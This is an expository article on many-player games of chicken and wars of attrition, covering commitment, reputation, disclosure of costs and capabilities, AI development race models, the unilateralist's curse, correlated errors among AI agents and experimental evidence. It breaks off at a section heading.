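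In one two-player example, a player who values the prize at v holds out for a time proportional to v², but the constant of proportionality can differ between the players. One player might hold out nine times as long as a rival with the same valuation because both expect this. For other distributions, the equilibria differ in how likely one player is to give in immediately. In either case, the distribution of types is not enough to predict who will yield.

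Several added assumptions can remove this freedom. One is a small chance that each player will never give in. Another is that winners pay partly for the time they were prepared to hold out, not only for the time they did. Castillo-Quintana and Miranda-Romero show that these two assumptions have mathematically identical effects and that both select the equilibrium in which the players behave alike. According to their abstract, this works only if there is a highest possible valuation, but according to a note in the appendix, their proof covers every distribution and the abstract needs correcting. They also report Myatt's result that a finite deadline leaves a single equilibrium.

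With more than two unequal players, Li likewise relies on types who never yield. If one player yields slightly too slowly, the others must yield faster to keep it waiting, so it falls further behind. Only one path avoids this growing imbalance.

The assumption that anyone might be committed is hard to dispute, since nobody can be completely sure that a rival is able to yield. But it selects a single equilibrium only if the players also agree on how likely commitment is and reason correctly from that probability. If two players already expect the same one of them to give way, they may not behave as the symmetric figures predict.

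### When several players must yield

If more than one player must yield, how quickly they do so depends on what happens to those who yield early. Bulow and Klemperer (1999), in *The Generalized War of Attrition*, model a market with N + K firms but room for only N. If a firm stops losing money when it leaves, the K − 1 firms with the least to gain from staying leave almost immediately, even though nobody can observe which firms these are. The remaining N + 1 then hold out against one another until one more leaves.

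The result is very different if firms that give up continue to bear the full cost until the contest ends, as when every firm in an industry suffers until the industry chooses a technical standard. Each firm's exit time then does not depend on how many must give up or on what the others have done. Levin's explanation is that a firm about to give up already knows it will not win, so it cares only about how soon the contest ends. If giving up earlier brought the end closer, it would do so instead of waiting its turn.

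Levin also analyzes an intermediate case with three players, one prize and hidden values spread evenly from 0 to 1. A player pays 1 per unit of time while competing and half as much after dropping out. On average, the first player drops out after 1/24 of a unit of time, and the second drops out 1/4 of a unit later.

Many-player chicken is closer to the case of the technical standard. A player who has yielded is still exposed to the catastrophe until enough others yield too, so we have no reason to expect many players to yield quickly. A player may also yield without preventing the catastrophe, and fear of this can stop any more players from yielding. Bulow and Klemperer's model leaves out this danger, because their firms pay for every moment they hold out and so somebody always gives up eventually.

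#### How the process stalls

Battaglini and Palfrey analyse this problem in a game where players join a collective action over time and cannot withdraw. International agreements often develop this way. For example, countries took an average of 810 days to ratify the 1992 United Nations climate convention.

When one yielder is enough, silence only causes delay. Any player who would rather yield than suffer the catastrophe eventually does so, if the catastrophe does not strike first. When several are needed, each yielder brings the group closer to safety, but each round in which nobody yields is evidence that the remaining players have high costs. Battaglini and Palfrey prove that if some players' costs may be too high for them ever to yield, then in every symmetric equilibrium yielding stops for good with positive probability. This can happen even if enough willing players remain.

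A three-player example shows how the process stalls. Suppose two players must yield, ratios are private and spread evenly from 0 to 1, and players can respond to one another almost instantly. Once one player yields, the other two are in the waiting game where only one must yield. If nobody has ruled out any ratios yet, they avoid the catastrophe with probability 0.81, so a player with a very low ratio gains by yielding first.

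As the silence continues, players learn that the remaining ratios are higher, and going first becomes less promising. Once they have ruled out all ratios below 0.53, the chance that the other two would avert the catastrophe is also about 0.53, so a player with a higher ratio would lose by going first. All three players have ratios above 0.53 about one time in ten, and the catastrophe is then certain, even though each would rather yield than suffer it.

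Waiting removes the one-shot equilibrium in which nobody yields. Battaglini and Palfrey show that when players can wait, and at least one can safely press on, every symmetric equilibrium has some chance of success. A player with a low enough cost can yield first without knowing whether anyone else will yield at the same moment, because the others will see this and can respond.

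## Does it pay to seem reckless when there are many rivals?

In a war of attrition, a player often wins if its rival suspects that it cannot yield. Players that can yield therefore have a reason to create that suspicion, either by making themselves unable to yield or by pretending to have done so.

### Against a single rival

The UN Food and Agriculture Organization's *Co-ordination and leadership in the unregulated common property* describes two fishermen who each earn 10 but would earn only 2 if foreign trawlers invaded their waters. Either could keep the trawlers out by lobbying the government, at a cost of 4. If one visibly refuses to lobby before the other has decided, the other will lobby, because that leaves him with 6 instead of 2. The first foresees this, so he refuses and keeps his 10.

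The refusal has to be unmistakable. If both fishermen can signal, each can answer the other, and neither clearly moves first. Poverty can have the same effect as a commitment. In another FAO example, one user of a shared resource is too poor to use it sparingly, so the richer user has to conserve it alone.

Even a small chance that a rival is reckless can make a player yield. A player with only one rival and a cost ratio of 0.1 will yield if it thinks there is more than a one-in-ten chance that the rival will press on whatever happens.

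### How ordinary players borrow a reputation

Kreps, Milgrom and colleagues (1982), in *Rational Cooperation in the Finitely-Repeated Prisoners' Dilemma*, showed how a small chance that a player has fixed behaviour gives an ordinary player a reason to imitate that behaviour. Two players, A and B, repeat a prisoner's dilemma a known number of times. Each earns 1 per round if both cooperate and 0 if both defect. If only one defects, the defector earns a > 1 and the other earns b < 0. Two ordinary players would always defect, because nothing deters them in the last round, which means nothing deters them in the round before, and so on. But B thinks there is a small chance q that A can only play tit-for-tat, cooperating at first and then copying B's previous move.

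If an ordinary A defects when tit-for-tat would cooperate, B learns that A is ordinary, and both defect from then on. A therefore earns at most a from defecting, and only in that round.

Over n remaining rounds, B can secure at least qn + b by cooperating until A defects, because B earns n if A really is a tit-for-tat player and otherwise suffers at most one bad round. If A keeps up the act by playing tit-for-tat, it never falls more than a − b behind B, because it repays each defection in the next round. A's earnings from the act therefore also grow with n, and exceed a if enough rounds remain.

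Kreps and colleagues prove that an ordinary A keeps up the act while more than (2a − 4b + 2q)/q rounds remain. With a = 1.5, b = −1 and q = 0.1, this threshold is 72 rounds, although they note that their bounds are loose. The threshold doesn't depend on the game's length, so in a very long game A keeps up the act almost throughout.

The player in this example pretends to be cooperative, but the method came from the same economists' work on firms that act tough to fight off new competitors. In repeated chicken, a player that yields once shows that it can yield, so it may refuse to yield in early rounds to protect its position in later ones.

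In the prisoner's dilemma, A's pretence can work even if B is not fooled. Suppose B knows that A is ordinary, but A is not sure that B knows. B then pretends to be deceived, because both players earn more while the pretence lasts. A bluffer in chicken cannot count on a rival to do the same, because a rival who sees through the bluff has no reason to yield.

In *Bargaining and Reputation*, Abreu and Gul (2000) analyse imitation in a setting closer to chicken. Two people are dividing a surplus, and each might be an obstinate type who always demands the same share and refuses anything less. An ordinary player first chooses an obstinate type to imitate. If it later softens its demand, it reveals that it is ordinary, and when the players can make offers frequently, this amounts to accepting the other side's demand. The players are therefore in a war of attrition. As in Kambe's equilibrium, if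 neither concedes, both must become certain at the same moment that the other is obstinate. The player whose reputation would take longer to build must therefore concede at the start with enough probability that, if it holds out, its reputation catches up.

For two players with a cost ratio of 0.1, only the ratio of their reputations determines who concedes at the outset. If A has a 0.01 chance of being a committed non-yielder and B has a 0.1 chance, the overall probability that A yields immediately, counting both its ordinary and committed types, is 1 − 0.01/0.1 = 0.9. This probability would be the same if the chances were 0.0001 and 0.001. B's expected loss is 0.01, compared with 0.1 when the reputations are equal. A slight appearance of recklessness is therefore valuable if the rival appears even less reckless. In Abreu and Gul's model, demanding a larger share weakens this advantage because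 the player takes longer to convince its rival.

Embrey, Fréchette and Lehrer (2015), in *Bargaining and reputation*, added obstinate types to a laboratory version of Abreu and Gul's game and found that participants mimicked them.

### When toughness puts others off

FAO extends the argument to repeated games with many players, where a player may build a tough reputation to get another to contribute. In *The Risks of a Reputation for Toughness*, the political scientist Ward (1987) warned against generalising from two players to many. In some n-person games, a tough reputation makes other players less likely to cooperate.

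In Ward's model, players estimate how likely each of the others is to commit to non-cooperation. Each time a player commits, the others raise their estimate, but by less than the time before. The effect on their behaviour depends on how many players must yield.

Suppose two of three players must yield, and A is building a reputation for toughness while B decides whether to yield. If A presses on, B's choice matters only if C yields, but if A yields, B's choice matters only if C presses on. A's toughness therefore encourages B to yield only if C is more likely to yield than to press on.

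Let B's cost ratio be 0.4. If C yields with probability 0.8 and A presses on with probability 0.1, B's choice matters with probability 0.1 × 0.8 + 0.9 × 0.2 = 0.26. This is below 0.4, so B presses on. If A's chance of pressing on rises to 0.9, the probability rises to 0.74 and B yields. But if C yields with probability only 0.2, B yields when A seems soft and presses on when A seems tough, because it no longer expects enough others to yield for its own yielding to prevent a crash.

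The same comparison works for larger groups. If k of n players must yield, and each player other than A and B yields independently with probability y, A's toughness makes B more willing to yield when

y > (k − 1)/(n − 1).

If seven of ten players must yield to avoid disaster, seeming tough helps one player, A, only if the others yield more than two-thirds of the time. If all ten must yield, it never helps. If one yielder is enough, A's seeming tough always makes another player, B, more willing to yield. A note in *The Risks of a Reputation for Toughness* confirms this last result for three players.

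Ward worried that governments would apply the lesson of two-player chicken to shared problems such as security and environmental stability. Many environmental problems get worse with each failure to cooperate, until the players must cooperate just to avoid disaster. A tough reputation from earlier rounds may then discourage others from cooperating just when it matters most.

### What if everyone can commit?

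In *Chickens, Whales and Lumpy Goods* (1982), Taylor and Ward treated commitment as a gamble on how many others will commit. A player who commits can leave others to yield if enough of them are still free to do so. If too many commit, catastrophe is certain.

Suppose three players have a public cost ratio of 0.1 and only one needs to yield. Before choosing whether to yield, they simultaneously decide whether to make an irrevocable, visible commitment to press on. Those who don't commit then play the ordinary game among themselves.

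A player that does not commit loses 0.1 on average, whatever the others do. If at least one other player is uncommitted, this is the usual loss in the randomising equilibrium, and if both others have committed, the player yields. The loss from committing depends on the others:

| Other players who commit | Probability | Loss from committing | Loss from not committing |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.48 | 0.01 | 0.1 |
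| One | 0.43 | 0 | 0.1 |
| Both | 0.10 | 1 | 0.1 |

The 0.01 in the first row is the chance that neither of two uncommitted players yields. If each player commits with probability p, it is indifferent when

0.01 × (1 − p)² + p² = 0.1,

which gives p ≈ 0.31. The probabilities in the table follow from this value.

Without the commitment stage, P is 0.032. With it, P is about 0.044, of which 0.029 comes from cases where all three players commit. The other cases contribute only 0.015, because the remaining players are more willing to yield when they know that someone else won't.

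The stage adds danger because players yield less often while their expected loss stays at 0.1, since each player is indifferent between committing and not committing. That loss is P plus 0.1 times the chance that the player yields. The stage lowers that chance from 0.68 to 0.56, which reduces the second part of the loss by about 0.013, so P rises by the same amount. Outsiders face the extra danger without any offsetting benefit.

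The same calculation for other group sizes gives these results:

| Players | Chance that each commits | P without commitment stage | P with commitment stage |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.10 | 0.010 | 0.018 |
| 3 | 0.31 | 0.032 | 0.044 |
| 5 | 0.54 | 0.056 | 0.067 |
| 10 | 0.76 | 0.077 | 0.083 |

Players in larger groups commit more often because it is less likely that all the others will too. The stage raises P by a smaller proportion in these groups, where P is already close to its upper limit of 0.1.

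If the three players instead decided in turn and could see earlier commitments, the first two would commit, the third would yield, and P would be 0. But each player would then want to commit early, and the rush could bring back the danger of simultaneous choices. Ward noted that the standard accounts of commitment do not explain whether one player's commitment leads others to follow or to back off.

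### Seeming strong and being strong

A player can also gain an advantage by seeming to care more about winning, without claiming that it cannot yield. Myatt (2025), in *The impact of perceived strength in the war of attrition*, distinguishes how much a player values winning from what its rival believes about that value. In chicken, the value of winning is the avoided cost of yielding. The paper's core result is that when two players face a very distant deadline, the one with the weaker perceived strength concedes almost immediately, even if it actually values winning more.

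An earlier version, *Instant Exit from the Asymmetric War of Attrition* (Myatt, 2005), explains the result through threats to hold out for a very long time. Only a player with a very high value could carry out such a threat. If A's possible values extend further into the high range than B's, A may be many times more likely than B to have a value that high. This makes A's threat more credible, although neither player is likely to be able to carry it out. B therefore gives way at once, whatever its actual value.

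Beliefs about a player's extreme values matter more than beliefs about its average. If the possible values follow normal distributions, the player with the wider spread is stronger because it is more likely to have a very high value, even if its average is lower. A player may therefore gain by keeping its rivals uncertain about its value, and it has a reason to spend effort on appearances.

The effect is weaker when the deadline is closer. In one of Myatt's examples, the stronger-looking player's value for winning averages 1 and the weaker-looking player's averages 2/3, waiting costs 1 per unit of time, and the deadline is at 10. If the weaker-looking player has its median value, it has a 37% chance of valuing winning more than its rival does, but only a 15% chance of winning. Myatt suggests that in a larger group the player who seems to have the lowest costs would provide a public good quickly,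 but the theorems do not cover that case.

### When bluffing fails

A reputation for recklessness is valuable only if rivals do not acquire the same one. For example, if two players who can wait each have a cost ratio of 0.1 and a 0.01 chance of being committed, P is 0.053. If one player raises its apparent chance of being committed to 0.1, and the players' beliefs are correct, its expected loss falls from 0.1 to 0.01. P falls to 0.006 because it is now clear who should give way. If the other player then does the same, both expected losses are 0.1, as they were at the start, and P rises to 0.060, above its original 0.053.

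Bargaining models show a related problem when everyone must agree. In *Commitment and Conflict in Unanimity Bargaining* (Miettinen and Vanberg, 2024), players can declare the minimum share they will accept before each round, and each declaration binds with some probability. An earlier version, *Commitment and Conflict in Multilateral Bargaining*, finds that an inefficient equilibrium always exists under unanimity. Efficient equilibria exist only if declarations are likely enough to bind and the group is small enough. Under majority rule, where a group can reach agreement without the holdouts, every equilibrium is efficient. In chicken, if not everyone must yield, a group can avert the catastrophe without a few holdouts, but it cannot stop them from benefiting.

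Commitments also fail if rivals do not believe them. Suppose one of three players with ratios of 0.1 has committed. If both rivals believe it and know that the other does too, P is 0.01. If neither believes it, each yields as often as in the ordinary three-player game, and P is 0.10. The committed player then loses 0.1 on average, the same as without committing, but P is over three times as high as it would have been without the commitment. Convincing everyone is harder in a large group. If each rival independently has a 90% chance of being convinced, two rivals are both convinced 81% of the time, but nine are all convinced only 39% of the time.

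Even a commitment that everyone believes is worth less when there are more rivals, because each rival can leave it to another to yield. The table shows the expected loss of a tough player when all cost ratios are 0.1 and only one player needs to yield. In the waiting game, the tough player has a 0.1 chance of being committed and each rival has a 0.01 chance. Without a special reputation, a player would lose 0.1 in either game.

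| Players | One choice, one player visibly committed | Waiting, one player with a tougher reputation |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.010 |
| 3 | 0.010 | 0.053 |
| 5 | 0.046 | 0.077 |
| 10 | 0.075 | 0.090 |

In the waiting game, a lone rival usually yields immediately because it has nobody else to rely on to yield. Two or more rivals with equal reputations hold out against one another, while the tough player waits and shares the danger. A reputation that cuts a player's expected loss by 90% against one rival cuts it by only 10% against nine.

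## Is it safer to reveal costs, capabilities and evidence of danger?

Making players disclose more about themselves may lower the chance of catastrophe, depending on what they disclose. It could help because a reputation for recklessness is useful only while rivals are unsure what a player would do. But rivals respond differently to learning how much a player would lose by yielding, how capable it is, or what it knows about the danger.

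### Costs and resolve

Suppose two players have independent ratios spread evenly from 0 to 1. If the ratios are private, each player yields when its own ratio is below 0.5, and P is 0.25. If both publish their ratios before choosing, they can agree that the player with the lower ratio will yield. P then falls to 0, and each player's average loss falls from 0.375 to 0.17.

The players need not agree on who should yield. The player with the lower ratio would still prefer the other to yield, and the randomising equilibrium still exists. In that equilibrium, each player presses on with a probability equal to the other's ratio, so P is the product of the two ratios. P averages 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25, the same as when the ratios were private.

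Disclosure does change which pairs are in danger. With private ratios, catastrophe is certain if both ratios are above 0.5 and impossible otherwise. With public ratios and no agreement, the probability of catastrophe averages 0.56 for pairs in which both ratios are above 0.5, and 0.15 for all other pairs. For example, a player with a ratio of 0.1 always yields if it cannot see its rival's ratio, but presses on 70% of the time if it can see that the rival's ratio is 0.7.

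The players also lose more on average, 0.5 each instead of 0.375. If some pairs agree that the player who would lose less by yielding will yield, and the rest randomise, any amount of agreement lowers P. But players are better off on average only if more than three in eight pairs agree.

For other ranges, disclosure can change P even if nobody agrees. Publishing the ratios lowers P from 0.14 to 0.09 when they range from 0 to 0.6, and raises it from 0.39 to 0.49 when they range from 0.4 to 1.

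#### When it pays not to know one's own cost

Morath (2011), in *Volunteering and the Strategic Value of Ignorance*, studies two people who can each find out for free what volunteering would cost them. Each sees whether the other has found out, but not what the other learned. They then wait for one another to volunteer, and waiting costs 1 per unit of time. If neither volunteers before a deadline, a random draw picks one of them. The model has no catastrophe, since somebody always volunteers in the end.

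In Morath's example, volunteering costs either 2 or 10. Let these be equally likely and the deadline be 2. A person who has not found out expects a cost of 6 and would rather wait for the draw, which costs 3 on average plus 2 for the wait. A rival who knows that its own cost is 2 cannot hope to outlast this person, so it volunteers at once. If both have found out, a low-cost person delays in the hope that the other also has a low cost. Morath's formulas give the following expected losses for one person:

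| | The other does not find out | The other finds out |
|---|---|---|
| **Does not find out** | 5.0 | 2.5 |
| **Finds out** | 4.5 | 3.2 |

Each person wants to learn their own cost if the other person doesn't learn theirs, and to remain ignorant if the other does. Ignorance works as a commitment to hold out. Their combined loss is 7.0 if only one learns their cost and 6.4 if both do, so a rule requiring everyone to assess their costs would help them as a pair. With a deadline of 4, the rule would be unnecessary, because each person would be better off learning their cost regardless of what the other did.

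This advantage depends on having time to wait. When players with evenly spread ratios choose only once, a player that visibly doesn't know its own ratio must act as if it were the average, 0.5. In the equilibrium where either player may yield, it loses 0.5, whereas it would lose 0.375 if it knew its ratio.

### Capabilities

The best-known warning against disclosure is about capabilities and comes from *Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013), which models n teams racing to build a powerful AI system. Each team has a capability drawn uniformly from 0 to μ and chooses a level of safety, s, between 0 and 1. Its score is its capability minus its safety, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's system succeeds with probability s and otherwise causes a disaster. A team values its own success at 1, a disaster at 0 and a rival's success at 1 − e, where e measures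 the enmity between teams. If μ is large, differences in capability usually decide the race, so cutting safety gains a team little.

This is a race with a safety trade-off, not strictly a game of chicken. Only the winner's safety matters, so a losing team's caution protects nobody. When e is 1, a team doesn't prefer a rival's success to a disaster. But as in chicken, each team can reduce a shared danger only by giving up some of its own advantage.

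Armstrong and colleagues compare three information conditions:

- No team knows any capability, including its own. Each then wins with probability 1/n. Cutting safety by a small amount x raises a team's chance of winning by x/μ, and winning instead of losing is worth s × e. The cut also adds a risk of x in the 1/n of cases where the team would have won anyway. The gain and the loss balance at s = μ/(en), or teams choose full safety if μ is at least en.
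- Each team knows only its own capability, c. Stronger teams can afford to be more careful, and each chooses s = c/(en − e + 1), up to a maximum of 1.
- Every team knows every capability. The leader's safety then depends on its lead over the runner-up. It chooses s = lead/e, up to a maximum of 1, which is just low enough to stop the runner-up from trying to overtake it.

The table gives the chance of disaster from their formulas when e is 1 and μ is 10.

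| Teams | No capabilities known | Only own capability known | All capabilities known |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0 | 0.013 | 0.097 |
| 5 | 0 | 0.005 | 0.219 |
| 10 | 0 | 0.091 | 0.376 |
| 20 | 0.500 | 0.524 | 0.576 |

The risk rises from left to right in every row. When teams know only their own capabilities, weak teams take the risks, and a weak team wins only if all the others are weak too. When all capabilities are public, even strong teams take risks if the race is close. The average lead is μ/(n + 1), which shrinks as teams are added, so the risk in the last column always rises with n.

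In the middle column, adding teams at first makes a weak winner less likely, a benefit that Armstrong and colleagues point out. The benefit doesn't last, because each team also cuts its safety when it has more rivals. With the values in the table, the risk is lowest with four teams, and it is higher with eight than with two.

Even with only two teams, publishing capabilities can be safer than keeping them private. If e and μ are both 0.5, the risk is 0.78 when teams know only their own capabilities and 0.67 when all capabilities are public.

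#### How much does a small lead matter?

In that model, the team with the highest score is certain to win. Emery-Xu, Park and Trager (2023), in *Uncertainty, information, and risk in international technology races*, add luck to a race between two states. If one state's score exceeds the other's by d, it wins with probability

1/(1 + exp(−m × d)).

The parameter m is the decisiveness of the race. A lead of 0.5 gives a 62% chance of winning when m is 1 and a 95% chance when m is 6. As m grows without limit, the model approaches Armstrong and colleagues' model.

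Emery-Xu and colleagues find that publishing capabilities is more dangerous than keeping them private only when decisiveness (m) is high. In the case they plot, with enmity of 0.9 and capabilities of up to 1.44, publishing becomes more dangerous when m exceeds about 6. But as m approaches infinity, the formulas of Armstrong and colleagues give a risk of 0.49 for these values whether capabilities are public or private. Secrecy is therefore clearly safer only in some decisive races.

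States learn from disclosure either that they are close, which tempts both to cut safety, or that they are far apart, which gives them less reason to compete. For two evenly matched states, a small cut in safety raises the chance of winning by m/4 times the size of the cut, so the temptation shrinks in proportion as m falls. A state that cannot see its rival's capability does not know whether the race is close, and its temptation shrinks more slowly as m falls. In every case, the race is at least as safe when states know nobody's capability as when each knows only its own.

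Emery-Xu and colleagues illustrate the benefit of disclosure with the missile race of the late 1950s. The United States believed that the Soviet Union was far ahead, partly because Khrushchev boasted about Soviet production, so it built missiles rapidly. By 1961 the United States had 40 missiles and the Soviet Union had 4. They illustrate the harm with the launch of Sputnik, which showed that the Soviet Union was slightly ahead in a close race and led Eisenhower to speed up the American satellite programme. These cases show that both effects are plausible, but not which is more common. Learning that one is behind may not encourage caution. *Falling Behind Drives Unsafe Development in an Idealised AI Race Experiment* (2026) reports that participants who fell behind chose unsafe development more often.

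Teams could also make disclosure less dangerous by reducing how much the loser loses. *Safe Transformative AI via a Windfall Clause* (Bova, Müller and Harack, 2021) adds a pledge to donate part of any enormous profits to good causes. Suppose that enmity (e) is 1, teams pledge half of the prize, and they regard a donation as 40% as bad as a disaster. Effective enmity then falls to 0.625, and the risk with five teams and public capabilities falls from 0.22 to 0.14. The paper also finds that publishing capabilities often makes firms more willing to join the pledge.

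#### When rivals can respond

Teams in these races choose their level of safety only once, so they cannot use what they learn to reward a rival's restraint. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms adjust their speed continuously. The risk of disaster begins when the more advanced firm's capability passes a safety threshold, which rises at a steady rate. If the risk is high enough, the firms can keep to a safe pace without outside enforcement. When new capabilities stay hidden until deployment, a firm can build a larger lead before its rival reacts, which makes a safe pace harder to sustain. Publishing capabilities therefore helps here because firms respond to what they see, which is much the same reason it can hurt in a single race.

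Detecting a rival's conduct faster does not always help. In *Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026), two firms choose when to stop developing a technology, and each suspects that the other may be of a type that never stops. If this suspicion is strong, both race until disaster strikes. If it is moderate, both may stop immediately, but faster detection can destroy that equilibrium because each firm would rather wait to confirm that the other has stopped. Stopping immediately becomes an equilibrium again only when detection is faster still.

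### Evidence of danger

So far, players have known how bad the catastrophe would be. If they are unsure, each may hold different evidence about the same danger. Bostrom, Douglas and Sandberg (2016), in *The Unilateralist’s Curse and the Case for a Principle of Conformity*, show that this causes trouble even when nobody is selfish. Any one of N agents can take an action that affects them all, such as releasing an altered organism. Each wants to act only if the action would do more good than harm, but has only an imperfect estimate of its value. If the action is harmful and each agent independently has a chance p of thinking it beneficial, the chance that somebody acts is

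1 − (1 − p)^N.

The most optimistic agent decides for everyone, and that agent's estimate is likely to be further from the truth in a larger group. Bostrom and colleagues call this the unilateralist's curse. In their example, the true value of acting is −1 and the agents' errors are normally distributed with a standard deviation of 1, so each agent's chance of acting, p, is 0.16. The chance that somebody acts is about 0.50 with four agents and 0.82 with ten.

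This corresponds to a game of chicken in which every player must yield to prevent the harm. If one agent yielding were enough, the harm would happen only if all four agents were wrong, which has a probability of 0.0006. But a single pessimist could then block a beneficial action, as one permanent member of the UN Security Council can block a resolution. If the true value were +1, at least one of the four agents would block the action half the time.

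#### Sharing what each player knows

If the four agents average their estimates and act on the result, their chance of a wrong decision is 0.02. If all four must yield to avoid harm, averaging lowers the chance of a harmful action from 0.50 to 0.02. If one yielder is enough, averaging raises that chance from 0.0006 to 0.02, because the group has one chance to notice the danger instead of four separate ones. Averaging would still prevent many false alarms in this second case.

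Agents who can't communicate can instead demand stronger evidence before acting. If true values vary around zero with a standard deviation of 1, Bostrom and colleagues calculate that each of two agents should act only if its estimate exceeds 0.54, and each of four only if it exceeds 1. The higher threshold would reduce the chance of four agents taking the harmful action in the example from 50% to 9%. To use this approach, agents must know roughly how many others could act and trust them to be equally cautious.

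Sharing evidence can itself be dangerous. *The Progressive*, an American magazine, worked out and published the mechanism of the hydrogen bomb because its staff believed nuclear secrecy did more harm than good.

Bostrom and colleagues recommend that agents defer more to the group, but admit that history may not support this advice. Much progress came from people who defied their contemporaries, and Daniel Ellsberg would probably not have leaked the Pentagon Papers if he had followed the majority of those with access to them. *The Unilateralist’s “Curse” Is Mostly Good* quotes this admission to argue against their conclusion. Bostrom and colleagues reply that successes may be more memorable than failures, and that earlier societies may have been too deferential for other reasons. The formula shows only that the harmful action becomes more likely as the number of independent agents grows, not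 how often the most optimistic agent is right.

#### What silence and haste reveal

Players who keep their evidence private still reveal some of it by what they do. Wagner (2018), in *Who goes first?*, studies agents who can each make a risky investment whose result would show everyone else whether it was worthwhile. Each has private evidence and would like another to go first. The longer nobody invests, the more pessimistic they become, since an agent with very favorable evidence would probably have invested already. When some are much better informed than others, the poorly informed tend to invest first, so a rival that acts early doesn't always have strong evidence.

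In chicken, the same kind of inference can make rivals' failure to yield falsely reassuring. Suppose a danger is real with probability 0.5, and each player independently receives a private warning with probability 0.8 if it is real and 0.2 if it is not. A player that receives a warning puts the chance of danger at 0.8. It then sees that no rival has yielded, and believes that half of all warned rivals would have yielded by now. Its estimate falls to 0.73 if it has one rival and to 0.09 if it has nine. But if the warned rivals were all waiting for somebody else to yield, their failure to yield was not evidence of safety. If the danger was real and all ten players had published their warnings, they would have seen eight warnings on average.

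Morath finds a related effect when two people would face the same cost of volunteering but only one knows what it is. If the deadline is short and the informed person does not volunteer at once, the other concludes that the cost is high and waits too.

Players have mixed motives for publishing warnings. A warning makes rivals more willing to yield, but it also reveals that the player who published it has reason to yield. Rivals should therefore be wary of warnings they cannot check.

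### When everyone is wrong together

Players who rely on the same data, methods or advisers tend to make the same mistakes. *Smart Alone, Blind Together* (2026), a study of teams of AI agents, gives an example with two beliefs that are each wrong 20% of the time. If a loss occurs only when both are wrong, its probability is 4% with independent errors and 20% with fully shared errors. If it occurs when at least one is wrong, its probability is 36% with independent errors and 20% with fully shared errors.

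The same reversal occurs in chicken. Suppose each player has a 0.1 chance of being reckless, which means pressing on whatever the others do, and otherwise has a publicly known cost ratio of 0.1. In the independent case, a separate draw determines whether each player is reckless, while in the shared case a single draw makes all of them reckless or none. The table gives P in the symmetric equilibrium, or in the safest symmetric equilibrium when all must yield.

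| Players | One yielder enough, independent | One yielder enough, shared | All must yield, independent | All must yield, shared |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.01 | 0.11 | 0.19 | 0.10 |
| 5 | 0.06 | 0.15 | 0.41 | 0.10 |
| 10 | 0.08 | 0.17 | 0.65 | 0.10 |

Shared recklessness keeps P at 0.1 or above for any number of players, because a single draw makes either all of them reckless or none. When recklessness is independent and one yielder is enough, ordinary players yield more often to compensate for rivals who may be reckless. With shared recklessness, an ordinary player knows that its rivals are ordinary too, so it yields no more often than it would if recklessness did not exist. P is therefore 0.1 + 0.9 × t^(n/(n−1)).

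Revealing who is reckless would not help, since each player already knows this from its own type. Adding a player with a separate source of evidence could help a great deal if only one player has to yield. If the new player has an independent 0.1 chance of being reckless, the chance that everybody is reckless falls from 0.1 to 0.01. But if all must yield, adding this player raises the chance that somebody is reckless from 0.1 to 0.19.

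Players also gain less from pooling their evidence when their errors are partly shared. If the errors in the example from Bostrom and colleagues have a correlation of 0.5, averaging four estimates leaves a 0.10 chance of a wrong decision, compared with 0.02 if the errors are independent. With a correlation of 0.5, averaging more estimates cannot bring the chance below 0.08.

*State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents* (2026) measured error correlations between openly available AI models from different families. For models that are right 80% of the time, most of the measured correlations imply that a majority vote would still have between 21% and 90% of a single model's error rate, even with infinitely many models voting. If models err together more on bad proposals than on good ones, unanimous approval can be weaker evidence that a proposal is good,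 because the models may all be making the same mistake.

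## Do people and AI models behave as the theory predicts?

In experiments with hidden costs, people who would lose less by yielding yield more often, as the cutoff rule predicts. They respond much less reliably to the number of other players. In the first three experiments below, a player yields by volunteering for something that benefits the whole group, and the catastrophe is only a missed payment.

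### When costs are hidden

Healy and Pate (2009), in *Asymmetry and Incomplete Information in an Experimental Volunteer's Dilemma*, had 144 students play 24 rounds, half of them in pairs and half in groups of six. In each round, each student drew a cost of volunteering, either $0.20 or $0.60, and everyone in the group received $1 if anybody volunteered. Students knew the others' costs in half of the sessions and only their own in the other half.

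The paper gives volunteering rates for the sessions with public costs and for all sessions combined. Equal numbers of students took part in the public-cost and hidden-cost sessions, so the hidden-cost rates can be calculated from the other two.

| Group size | Cost of volunteering | Predicted rate, hidden costs | Observed rate, hidden costs | Observed rate, public costs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | $0.20 | 100% | 78% | 71% |
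| 2 | $0.60 | 0% | 36% | 26% |
| 6 | $0.20 | 55% | 60% | 40% |
| 6 | $0.60 | 0% | 11% | 14% |

Lower costs make volunteering more likely, as the theory predicts, but there is no sharp cutoff above which volunteering stops. In pairs, more than a third of high-cost students volunteered, when the theory predicts that none would. They lost money on average by volunteering, because their partners volunteered 57% of the time.

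In groups of six, the predicted rate of volunteering among low-cost students drops to about 42% once it allows for the correlation between the costs drawn. The observed rate is close only to the prediction that ignores this correlation. At the observed rates, the chance that nobody else in a low-cost student's group would volunteer was only about 6%, so not volunteering would have paid better on average.

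#### Why more volunteering did not help

Students volunteered more often when costs were hidden. The rate was 57% rather than 48% in pairs, and 36% rather than 27% in groups of six. Yet Healy and Pate found no gain in welfare, which they attributed to the students' inability to coordinate.

The volunteering rates imply that nobody volunteered in about 18% of pairs with hidden costs and 19% of pairs with public costs. They also imply that nobody volunteered in about 15% of groups of six, whether costs were hidden or public.

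Hiding costs helped some pairs and hurt others. When two students could see that one had a low cost and the other a high cost, the low-cost student volunteered 92% of the time and the high-cost student 16%. When they could not see this, the rates were about 78% and 36%. The chance that neither volunteered doubled from 7% to 14%, and the chance that both volunteered when one would have been enough doubled from 14% to 28%.

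Pairs in which both students had low costs did better when costs were hidden. Both students failed to volunteer 5% of the time, compared with 24% when costs were public and each more often left it to the other. But these pairs were only half as common as mixed ones, so losses in the mixed pairs nearly cancelled their gains. Students paid for more volunteering when costs were hidden but gained almost nothing from it, so their average earnings fell by about 3 cents a round in pairs and 1 cent in groups of six.

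Disclosure did help the mixed pairs, where most students acted as if they had agreed that the one with the lower cost should yield.

### Teams of 3, 30 and 300

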